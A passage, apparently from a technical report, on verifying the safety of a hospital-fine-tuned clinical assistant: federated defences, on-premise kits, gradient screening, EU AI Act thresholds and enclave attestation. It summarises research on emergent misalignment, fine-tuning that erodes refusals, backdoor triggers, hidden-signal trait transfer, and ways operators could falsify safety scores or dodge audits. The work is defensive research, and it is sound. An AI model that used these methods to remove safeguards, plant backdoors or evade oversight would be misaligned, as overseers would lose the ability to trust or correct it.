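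This result is compatible with the earlier finding of no visible grouping among the participants' updates. Ye and colleagues compared the updates with one another and had no labelled examples, whereas Tao and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the difference. The probe learned from the same collections of unsafe text that the researchers later used in the test, although not from the same examples, so it may do much worse on a kind of unsafe data that nobody has labelled. Tao and colleagues add that a probe for one model may not work for another, and that all participants must start with the same random LoRA weights.

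The probe also helps to show why a limit on update size is a poor substitute. Tao and colleagues scale every update to the same length before classifying it, so the probe identifies unsafe participants only by the direction of their updates. A proof about an update's length would have given the server no information about its direction.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to models that learn one task after another. In *Safe-FCL*, the server retrains its detector for each new task while preserving what the detector learned from earlier ones. The server also compares each part of a participant's update with the usual changes to that part, so it can reduce the influence of a suspicious part without discarding the rest. After four tasks, 92.54% of responses passed a rule-based safety check, compared with 92.13% for the best version of Safe-FedLLM and 53.79% for ordinary averaging.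 The percentages are consistent with 429 questions per task, so the improvement over Safe-FedLLM is about seven answers out of 1,716. The advantage was larger after the third task, at 85.47% against 80.50%. Ma and colleagues did not test attackers who coordinate or adapt to the defence.

Both systems require the server to read what secure aggregation hides, and neither paper discusses this conflict. Safe-FedLLM uses the term "secure aggregation rule" for its average with safety factors, not for the cryptographic protocol. FedDetox doesn't discuss secure aggregation either, though its filter would be compatible with it.

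| Defence | What the server has to read | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit (Lycklama and colleagues) | A proof about each hidden update | Works, and the researchers designed it for this |
| Filter on the device (Zhu and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the combined update | Works if the participants really run the filter |
| Probe (Tao and colleagues) | Each participant's LoRA update | Does not work as described |
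| Detector for successive tasks (Ma and colleagues) | Each participant's LoRA update, part by part | Does not work as described |
| Safety training at the end (Ye and colleagues) | The combined model | Works |

None of the three defences that still work lets the server identify which hospital supplied unsafe notes. The filter comes closest, but only the hospital itself sees what it flags. A vendor who relies on the filter has to trust each hospital to run it, which is reasonable if the danger is carelessness but not if it is sabotage.

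There are several ways around the conflict, each with a drawback. The server could ask for sums over small groups and compare them. A group of fifty phones still hides each user fairly well, but three hospitals cannot form a useful group. Alternatively, a hospital could prove in zero knowledge that its update passes the probe. This might be practical because the probe is a simple weighted sum, but the hospital would normally have to know the probe, and a dishonest hospital could then look for harmful updates that pass. An enclave could also read the updates, apply the probe and release only the weighted sum. Google already processes data from its keyboard users in enclaves, but the hospitals would have to trust the hardware.

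It may be more sensible for three hospitals to give up secure aggregation and let the vendor, or an auditor bound by confidentiality, read the individual updates. Differential privacy would then limit what the updates reveal about any patient. Each hospital would have to add noise to its own update before sending it, which reduces accuracy more than adding noise once to the sum.

### Testing the model where the data are

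The vendor can also use *federated evaluation*, in which the server sends each hospital the current model and a test program. Each hospital runs the test on records it kept out of training and returns only totals, which it can mask the same way it masks its updates.

Suppose the vendor wants to know how often the assistant's summaries omit a drug allergy. Hospital A finds 12 omissions in 400 summaries, hospital B 9 in 300, and hospital C 30 in 300. The server receives only the combined result, 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%. The vendor can't tell from this that the rate is 10% at hospital C and 3% at the other two. Hospital C's doctors may, for example, record allergies in an unusual place. To find such differences, the vendor would have to request separate results for each hospital, or for groups such as children and patients with many prescriptions, and each breakdown discloses a little more about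 the data.

Existing platforms let the hospitals control such requests. According to Kassem and colleagues, the platform from the company Apheris lets whoever manages a data set decide which users may run which computations on it, and within what limits. The raw data stay where they are, and the platform combines the results. Flower, another framework, can restrict sensitive sites to running programs that a trusted party has checked and signed.

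Federated evaluation makes some tests possible that neither the vendor nor a hospital could otherwise run. One is the memorisation test that Google ran on VaultGemma. Each hospital can run it on its own notes with the current weights and report only the number of matches. Staff can also investigate freely, but only in their own hospital's notes. For example, they can type a strange phrase from a note into the assistant as soon as they find it.

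The totals are reliable only if the hospitals report honestly. A hospital that had planted notes or was embarrassed by its results could report zero, and secure aggregation would make it impossible to single out the false number. A regulator could reduce this risk by sending an inspector to repeat the test at a hospital.

### Debugging without real examples

Combined results from many devices can show that something has gone wrong without showing what. An engineer would normally read a few examples to find out. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy et al., 2019) proposes using synthetic examples when engineers aren't allowed to read the real ones. The engineer writes a rule that selects examples of interest, such as those the main model gets wrong. Each device applies the rule to its own data, and the devices jointly train a second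 model to generate similar examples. Differential privacy limits how much this second model can reveal about any one user.

The researchers tried this on a simulated phone keyboard, using text from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They added a fault that joined the first two words of 10% of the sentences, so that the keyboard's model no longer recognised them. From the totals, an engineer could tell that unknown words had become more frequent, but not why. The second model therefore learned to spell out the unknown words. Its most probable words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle" without the fault, but "i have" and "i am" with it, which suggests that the program had failed to separate words.

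The hospitals could use the method similarly. If one hospital's export software dropped decimal points, synthetic notes might show patients taking 25 milligrams of a drug that doctors normally prescribe in 2.5-milligram doses. Augenstein and colleagues list six tasks for which engineers usually read data, including checking random examples, labelling them by hand and looking for groups missing from the training set. They tested three of these tasks and chose faults that even crude synthetic examples would reveal, whereas labelling would require much more realistic examples.

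Synthetic notes are unlikely to expose the planted trigger phrase, because a strong privacy guarantee for each patient will probably keep the second model from reproducing something found in only a handful of patients' notes. If the guarantee covers a whole hospital instead, the noise needed to hide one hospital among three would probably obscure the dropped decimal points as well.

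## On-premise fine-tuning: when the vendor never sees the data

In on-premise fine-tuning, the vendor may receive nothing from a hospital, not even a combined update. The vendor can test the base model thoroughly before shipping it with the training program, but the version that doctors use exists only after the hospital has trained it.

### What a fine-tuning kit contains

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses, sells such kits. According to its *Private Deployment*, a customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. *Private Deployment Overview* lists the models, the software that answers queries and a fine-tuning framework among the components. The customer supplies the computers and the data, and can disconnect the installation from the network. By default, the installation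 sends nothing back to Cohere. On a product page, *Private deployments*, Cohere promises that fine-tuned models stay with the customer and that it has "zero access to the data you process".

Forge, which the French company Mistral AI launched in March 2026, includes the training recipes Mistral uses for its own flagship models. Customers who train on their own machines pay Mistral a licence fee but nothing for computing, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. Mistral's head of product said of the customers' data, "We don't see anything of it." For a further fee, Mistral's researchers will work alongside the customer's staff. A researcher hired by a hospital would know the recipe and might also see patient notes, so the separation between the two would then depend on that researcher's confidentiality agreement.

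The evaluation tools listed in Mistral AI's *Forge* are mainly for the customer. They test the model against the customer's own goals, rerun old tests after each change to find drops in performance, and record every version of the model, data and settings. Those records would be very useful to an auditor, but they also stay at the hospital.

A vendor that fears theft of its weights can ship them encrypted. In a design published by the chip maker NVIDIA, a separate service releases the decryption key only after attestation confirms that the customer's machine runs the approved software. Fortanix (2026) sells a product based on NVIDIA's technology. NVIDIA and Fortanix both describe running a finished model rather than fine-tuning one, although NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the hardware can also protect fine-tuning data.

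### Tuning against a stand-in

An older idea keeps most of the weights away from the customer without special hardware. In *Offsite-Tuning* (2023), Xiao and colleagues divide the model into small trainable *adapters* and a large fixed remainder. The vendor sends the hospital the adapters and an *emulator*, a compressed imitation of the remainder. The hospital trains the adapters using the emulator, and the vendor then plugs them into the full model.

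The emulator only has to give a roughly correct direction for changing the adapters. It must not be too accurate, or the hospital could keep it and use it instead of the vendor's model. Before any tuning, the emulators for two models that Xiao and colleagues compressed scored 1.2 to 6.5 percentage points lower than the full models on each of eight tasks. After tuning, the adapters worked better in the full models than in the emulators.

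This gap is a problem for safety tests, because the hospital can test the adapters only together with the emulator. Suppose it asks for a lethal drug combination and gets a useless answer. The adapters may have preserved the model's refusals, or the compression may have removed the knowledge of pharmacology, in which case the full model might answer correctly. A more faithful emulator would make the test more informative but would also reveal more of the model. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result, but an emulator that is accurate about safety would probably be accurate about other things too.

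The vendor can test the assembled model with its own questions, but not for what the adapters memorised from the notes.

### Why the base model's results do not carry over

A kit will probably come with a report of the vendor's safety tests, but that report describes the base weights, which the hospital is about to change. Several experiments show that the results may not hold even approximately after fine-tuning, even if the hospital's notes are harmless and the training is short.

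*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect its authors first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

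Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance for teaching. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behthe answers, not just their content. A programmer who read the 6,000 examples might notice the flaws and predict that the model would write insecure code, but probably not that it would praise Nazi ideology.

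The tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A regulator who checked only that the clinical assistant refuses 99 of 100 requests for a lethal drug combination could therefore approve a model that had become dangerous in other ways. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a certain trigger.

Bad medical advice can have the same effect as insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. Most data sets that cause the effect are at least partly synthetic. In one experiment, incorrect answers written by people also made a model broadly misaligned, but the misalignment came with incoherence, which a doctor would probably notice. Whether ordinary errors in hospital records could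 cause broad misalignment is an open question.

### How common the effect is

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 prompts of their own to compare models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models were very large, with 235 and 671 billion weights.

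Stopping the training early often helped. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues, who had tracked a model with 32 billion weights during training, doubted that such a simple measure would work. The disagreement matters less for a kit, because somebody has to test the checkpoints to know when to stop, and only the hospital has them.

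Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen's low value may partly reflect the training method, since LoRA changed only some of the pathways in that model.

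Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it did produce a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on wrong mathematics also produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. A vendor could therefore run the best-known test, get a perfect result and miss a substantial change.

Tests on the base model still have some value. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A vendor might use this to choose questions for the kit, but somebody would still have to put them to the model after fine-tuning.

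### Safety loss from harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment by Rim and colleagues in which such fine-tuning increased the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the usual design. Certain harmless examples can do much more damage. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 of them can severely damage a model's safety. Filters for toxic text don't catch these examples because they aren't toxic.

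The harmless examples that do the most damage tend to resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in the gradients they produce, according to earlier work summarized in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning models that process speech on harmless recordings selected for their proximity to harmful content raised the share of successful attacks from below 10% to as much as 87.12%.

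The researchers picked those recordings to find out how bad the effect can get, so a hospital's notes would probably do less damage. But a person reading the notes can't see this kind of resemblance. Measuring it requires the model, which the kit brings to where the notes are kept.

### Screening the notes with the model's own gradients

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use gradients to estimate how much each training example would harm the model's safety. They first need a measure of safety for which a gradient exists. They give the model a harmful request and compare how strongly it favours "I" (as in "I can't help with that") over "Sure" as the first word of its reply. The difference is the safety score S. For each training example x, they then calculate

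harm(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training error on that example and ∇S is the gradient of the safety score. The dot means that one multiplies the two numbers for each weight and adds up the results. (In practice the training program may first rescale the error gradient, as it does in normal training.)

Suppose a model has two weights, a note's error gradient is (0.3, −0.1), and the safety gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The harm score is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.13. Training moves the weights against the error gradient to reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights change by −0.003 and 0.001, so the safety score changes by −0.003 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.2 = −0.0013. A positive harm score therefore means training on the note makes the model less likely to refuse.

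GradShield first fine-tunes a model on all the data and tests it. If the model passes, the process ends. If it fails, the program scores every example, estimates a cutoff from the distribution of scores, removes the examples above it and trains again from the original weights. The program can adjust the cutoff and repeat this a few times. If no version is both safe and useful enough, it rejects the job.

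Hu and colleagues tested GradShield on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 dialogues and their summaries, a task similar to the clinical assistant's. When they added 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, 98% of harmful requests succeeded against the tuned model. GradShield reduced this to 1%, and Llama Guard, which judges only the text, did almost as well at 7%. The gap between the two defences was much larger for 100 examples that shift the model's identity without containing anything openly harmful. Without a defence, 75% of harmful requests succeeded. Llama Guard reduced this to 53%, and GradShield reduced it to 1% without lowering the quality of the summaries.

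Scoring the examples takes about as long as one training pass, which adds 25% to a job with four passes. If the model fails the first test, it must also be fully retrained at least once, which adds more time than the scoring.

The method might handle notes about overdoses better than a text filter would. But Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is reliable, and they exclude backdoors, such as the planted trigger phrase. Their results concern compliance with harmful requests and don't show whether the score would detect emergent misalignment. The preference for "I" over "Sure" may be a poor guide to emergent misalignment, because models trained on insecure code usually still refuse such requests.

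GradShield is designed for vendors that train models on customers' uploaded data. In an on-premise kit, the hospital would run it, and staff could skip the screening or screen one set of notes and train on another. The hospital could commit to its notes before the screening, and an inspector could later repeat the training from the committed notes and compare the weights. This would be expensive and would require the hospital to show the inspector its records. An enclave that performs both the screening and the training on the same data is probably more practical.

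### Tests, thresholds and reports that the hospital controls

The kit can also include an encrypted set of test questions. The program tests both the base model and the tuned one on them, which separates the effect of the hospital's training from weaknesses the base model already had. Encryption prevents the hospital from training on the questions, but the program has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary computer, the hospital's administrators could copy them once they are decrypted.

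The hospital could commit to the tuned weights before the vendor sends new questions, so that it can't adjust the model to them. But the hospital could still run the questions on the untouched base model and report those answers as the tuned model's. To rule this out, an inspector could load the committed weights on a separate machine and repeat the test, or the hospital could use attested execution.

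The vendor also has an incentive to cheat. It wants satisfied customers, and a hospital that can't read the questions can't tell whether they are too easy. A regulator or another outside body should therefore write the questions.

The program could block deployment of the tuned model if it scores below a threshold, but the result would depend on which questions are used. If the limit were 10% misaligned answers, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code would fail on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions (20%) and pass on their larger set of 48 (6%).

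If the hospital can read the weights, it can ignore even a well-chosen threshold, because its staff can copy the weights and run them with other software. To enforce the threshold, the training program could keep the tuned weights encrypted and release the key only after the model had passed. OPAQUE, a security company, has proposed an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

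Finally, the kit could send the vendor only the test scores. A separate score for each kind of misbehaviour would be much more informative than a single total, given what Domingues and colleagues found, and would still reveal very little about patients. The vendor could compare scores across many customers to learn which base models lose their safeguards most easily.

The hospital could change the scores before sending them out. A digital signature from the program would not prevent this on an ordinary computer, because an administrator could extract the signing key. If an enclave holds the key, the administrator can't reach it. A dishonest vendor could also hide fragments of patients' notes in the last digits of a score. The hospital can prevent most of this by fixing the report's format in advance, rounding the numbers and having someone read the report before it goes out. Rounding to whole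 percentages leaves room to hide only a few letters' worth of information per report.

### What changes when the vendor hosts the training

In *hosted fine-tuning*, the customer uploads the examples and the vendor trains the model. Mistral AI's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* describes such a service, which the company now marks as deprecated. The vendor can read and screen the data, test the tuned model, and refuse to release it if it fails. The customer can't falsify any of these steps because it never controls the program or the machine.

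An auditor who reads the data can still miss harmful fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor missed most of the harmful fine-tuned models even when it read their data. *Safety Offset Learning* mentions an attack that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each training example looks innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on sequences of numbers written by a misaligned model made another model misaligned. This worked even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which left nothing a reader could have found objectionable.

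The host's main advantage is therefore that it holds the tuned weights and can run any tests it likes on them. A hospital could give an evaluator the same advantage by sharing the weights but not the records. However, the evaluator might be able to infer something about the notes from the weights, and the vendor would have to agree to let a third party hold its model.

### Who is responsible for the changed model in the EU

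The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it was made. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models). In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission presumes that a change is this significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

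According to the law firm Freshfields, if the hospital doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. A hospital that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its modification, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The clinical assistant would fall far below the threshold. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Suppose the vendor trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, and a hospital makes three passes through 100,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each. The hospital would train on 300 million tokens, one fifty-thousandth of the original amount, while the threshold would be 5 trillion tokens. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on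 obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission states in the guidelines that it expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

So the vendor normally remains the provider of the base model, and the hospital does not become the provider of a new one. Other laws, including the Act's rules for AI systems and medical device rules, may still make either of them responsible for the assistant as a product. The compute threshold applies only to outsiders who modify a model. Orrick notes that if the vendor fine-tunes the model, or someone else does so on its behalf, the result counts as the same model and remains the vendor's responsibility. This could matter if the vendor's researchers ran the training at the hospital, or if the tuned weights went back to the vendor for sale to others.

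The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026. The figure comes from the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. According to the news site PYMNTS, the Commission had said it would not enforce model providers' duties before August 2, 2026. That date has passed.

Computing power is a poor measure of the changes described above. Fine-tuning on the 100 identity-shifting examples that undid most of Llama's refusals, or the 6,000 examples that misaligned GPT-4o, took only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, calls the threshold an indicative rule of thumb and says the core test is whether the change is significant. A regulator could therefore argue that a small modification significantly changed a powerful model's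 systemic risk by removing its safeguards. To make that case, the regulator would need test results for the tuned model, which only the hospital can produce unless it lets someone else run the tests.

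## Trusted hardware: what a signed enclave report proves about training

The test scores from an on-premise kit are weak evidence because the hospital controls the computer and can change the scores before sending them. An enclave takes away most of that control, even from the machine's owner. Its attestation report also lets the vendor, the other hospitals and a regulator check remotely which program handled the notes.

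### From a key in the chip to the patients' notes

Suppose the vendor and the three hospitals rent a machine from a cloud company and want to train the clinical assistant in an enclave there. The hospitals send encrypted notes and want to release the decryption keys only to a program they have approved.

At the factory, the chip maker builds a unique secret key into each processor. The maker also issues certificates for the keys the processor uses to sign its reports. Anyone can use the maker's public certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

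While the machine runs, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to the separate memory chips, using a key that no software can read. The cloud company's software still manages the memory and can tell which parts are in use, but it can read the contents only in encrypted form. Current server processors from Intel and AMD protect an entire *virtual machine* (a complete operating system and its programs) this way. GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, need their own protection. NVIDIA's newer GPUs have their own keys and signed reports, and they encrypt data passing between them and the main processor.

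During start-up, the machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware to the operating system and the programs. It combines each hash with the result so far:

m′ = H(m ‖ H(s))

Here m is the measurement so far, s is the next piece of software, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. A change in any piece of software changes every later measurement, and software that loads afterwards cannot restore the original value.

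To get a report, a hospital sends the machine a random number. The processor signs this number together with the measurement, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The measurement is only a string of characters, so the hospital still has to find out which software produces it. This is easiest with a *reproducible build*, where anyone who compiles the published source code with the same tools gets the same file and therefore the same hash. For the GPU, the hospital has to rely on NVIDIA. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier checks the GPU's signature and certificates, then compares its measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

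If the vendor's training program is secret, the hospitals can't compile it. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the source code, build the program and tell the hospitals which hash to expect. The hospitals would depend on the auditor's judgement, but they would no longer have to trust the vendor to run the version the auditor read.

Once the values match, a key service sends the decryption keys to the enclave. The service can also run in an enclave, which the hospitals check first. Schambach and colleagues warn against giving the keys to the whole virtual machine, because an administrator of the cloud software can open a command line inside it with full privileges. Their system measures the AI program separately and releases the keys only to that program.

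The operator also publishes the approved hashes in a *transparency log*, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The three hospitals can use the log to check that they were all offered the same software. Otherwise, the operator could show two of them the approved program and give the third a version that leaks that hospital's notes.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a specific program started on genuine hardware. If the program hashes its inputs and adds the result to the report, the report also proves which inputs the program used. It does not prove that the program is safe, because an enclave will also run a program that rewards good-looking reasoning.

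The inputs may also be false or tampered with. Allen and colleagues note that trusted hardware can confirm which website data came from, but not that the site's data is accurate. Similarly, an enclave can confirm that it trained on the file hospital B committed to, but not whether someone planted notes in that file beforehand.

A more technical weakness is that the measurement can leave out settings that affect a program's behaviour. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised such settings in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. If the instruction to reward reasoning were in an unmeasured settings file, the clinical assistant's training program would have the same hash with or without that instruction.

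The report also covers only one training run. The vendor could train ten versions in enclaves and show the regulator the report for the best one, or keep training the weights elsewhere after they leave the enclave. The regulator can detect further training by comparing the hash of the deployed weights with the one in the report. To detect the nine discarded versions, the regulator would need a record of every run.

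### Binding the weights to a program and a dataset

A regulator who repeats a training run to check it may get different weights from the same code and data, as Aguirre and Millet point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024). One reason is that GPUs do many additions in parallel, and rounding makes the result depend on their order. Special software can keep the order the same, but an ordinary training program does not.

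Aguirre and Millet therefore proposed recording the link between inputs and weights during training. Their prototype, AICert, used a security chip found in most servers to bind fine-tuned weights to the code and data. It worked only with public data on Microsoft's cloud and could not detect poisoned data. No third party had audited it. As of August 2025, RAND's security guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still advised against using it in production.

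*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for language models. The system protects both the CPU and the GPU. For fine-tuning, its signed report covers hashes of the base model, the training settings, the dataset and the finished weights. A regulator can check the report without receiving any of these files.

Hashing the dataset is harder than it sounds. Large datasets stay on a disk outside the enclave, and training programs read the records in random order. If the program hashed the whole file only at the start, the machine's owner could replace records afterwards. The system therefore hashes each record when the program reads it and multiplies the results:

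h(D) = Πᵢ h(dᵢ ‖ i) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by the large prime q. Suppose q is 101 and three records have the hashes 4, 7 and 9. Multiplied in any order, the hashes give 252, which leaves a remainder of 50. If someone replaces the second record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 288 and the remainder is 86. The position number i reveals whether someone has swapped two records on the disk. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

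Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions and answers with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, which took about four and a half hours. Attestation and hashing added 0.2% to the training time when the dataset fitted into protected memory and 1.4% when it stayed on disk, in addition to the enclave's own overhead. Preparing a dataset on disk took 60% longer, because the preparation itself is quick compared with the hashing.

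The regulator can link several reports through their hashes. One might show that the hospitals' notes passed through an approved filter, a second that training on the filtered notes produced certain weights, and a third that a model with those weights refused 992 of 1,000 dangerous requests. An enclave can also keep the test questions secret from the vendor and the weights secret from the tester. It can even run a language model that searches the notes for an evaluator who isn't allowed to read them.

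### Google's keyboard models

Google's production system for Gboard, its Android keyboard, uses most of this chain. In the older version, phones computed updates and a server combined them. Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 that phones now upload encrypted training data instead, and enclaves on Google's servers do the training.

Before uploading anything, a phone gets a public encryption key from a key service that runs in a group of enclaves. The phone checks that the public log lists both the service's software and an *access policy*. The policy contains the full text of the Python program that is allowed to process the data, along with hashes of the software that runs it. The phone then encrypts its data and ties them cryptographically to the policy.

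Later, the key service gives the decryption keys only to an enclave that matches the policy. This enclave runs the program and can pass part of the work to other enclaves after checking their measurements. Because the program is public, anyone can examine how it limits each phone's influence, how much noise it adds and what it releases. In an example policy from Google, the program stops with an error if its calculated privacy loss exceeds a fixed maximum.

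After a crash, the program may restart only from a state saved at or after its latest model release. For example, if it releases a noisy version of the model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, it may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205. If it restarted from an earlier round, it could release the model for round 200 again with fresh noise, and the operator could learn more about the data by comparing the two versions. The decryption keys also expire, for instance after 30 days, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

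Daly and colleagues measure privacy loss as *zCDP* (zero-concentrated differential privacy), a single number ρ for which lower values mean stronger privacy. Suppose a program releases one sum, which a single person can change by at most Δ, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then

ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

Doubling the noise therefore cuts ρ to a quarter. The values for separate releases add up, and a standard formula converts the total into the ε and δ used earlier:

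ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Google's previous English model had a ρ of 0.641 after adjusting for the same training method, and the best new model had a ρ of 0.215. With a δ of one in ten billion, these correspond to an ε of about 8.3 and 4.7. A live test with 3.5 million devices per group found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often users changed the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

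The improvement came largely from better scheduling. The old system's server could use only the phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi at the time. The new system has all the data before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training the English model, the old system used a phone up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart, while the new one used it at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Because each phone contributes fewer times and at longer intervals, the new system needs less noise for the same guarantee.

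More phones also contributed. For a Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Over 38 days, the old system had trained on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point.

The largest model so far has 10 million weights, and the system does not yet use GPUs. A base model with eight billion weights, which would be modest for the clinical assistant, is 800 times larger. Gboard is therefore good evidence that the chain of keys, policies and public programs works with millions of participants, but not that it works for training large language models.

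### Why hidden per-user code does not weaken the privacy guarantee

Google lets a program's author keep secret the steps that process each user's data separately, before the published part combines the results. The differential privacy guarantee still holds when these steps are hidden.

Let f be the hidden code and M the published program. If two datasets D and D′ differ only in one user's record, f(D) and f(D′) also differ only in that user's processed record. The guarantee for M covers every such pair, so

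Pr[M(f(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(f(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose the published program caps each user's contribution at 1 and adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. Even if the hidden code turns one user's text into 1,000,000, the published program reduces it to 1 before adding it to the other users' contributions.

The guarantee would fail if the hidden code could see several users' data at once. The code could then copy Alice's message into a thousand other records, so removing Alice would change a thousand contributions. Daly and colleagues also make an exception for side channels, which are observable effects of a computation, such as how long it takes.

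### Safety claims that survive hidden code

The vendor would like a similar arrangement for safety, publishing a small part of its training program and hiding the rest. Daly and colleagues do not discuss this, so what follows is an inference from how their privacy guarantee works. That guarantee holds because the published code enforces a limit whatever the hidden code produces. A safety claim should also hold despite hidden code if published code can enforce it in the same way.

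One such claim is that the finished assistant passes a fixed test. As with the threshold in an on-premise kit, the published code could release the weights only if the assistant passes. Any assistant whose weights leave the enclave has then passed, whatever the hidden code did, provided that the test questions arrive only after the weights are final.

Some claims about the run could also be verified when part of the code is secret. Suppose the vendor wants to keep its reward function secret, and the regulator wants to know that the function doesn't score the assistant's written reasoning. The published code could remove the reasoning from each response and pass only the final answer to the reward function, which runs in isolation. The reward function then can't score the reasoning directly, whatever its code contains. Training could still change the reasoning indirectly, because it favours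 whatever reasoning leads to highly rated answers.

The claim that the assistant has no backdoor is no longer justified. Hidden code that processes each patient's notes separately could add the same trigger phrase and drug recommendation to all of them. The model could then learn the backdoor from everyone's notes, and the privacy guarantee would still hold because no single patient would have too much influence.

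Differential privacy limits what a single planted note can do. With ε = 1 per note, and ignoring δ, a note can raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. But for ten planted notes together, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

### What GPU enclaves cost in training

Most published figures for GPU enclaves are for running a finished model, which is much less demanding than training on several GPUs. During training, GPUs constantly exchange gradients, and in an enclave the sender has to encrypt each message and the receiver has to decrypt and check it.

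Early results were discouraging. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that each step of training the language model GPT-2 XL on four GPUs took 41.6 times as long with the protection on. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced this to 3.03 times. The paper also found that the number of exchanges grows with the number of GPUs.

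Confidential computing slows training much less on newer hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports results from a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for one with about 43 billion, of which only some are active at a time. With 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the first model's slowdown rose to 24%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

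They measured an overhead of about 1% to 3% for running finished models with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some common configurations. Differences in configuration may partly explain why results vary so much. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a single GPU of the previous generation processed 17.7% less text with one model and 21.1% less with another.

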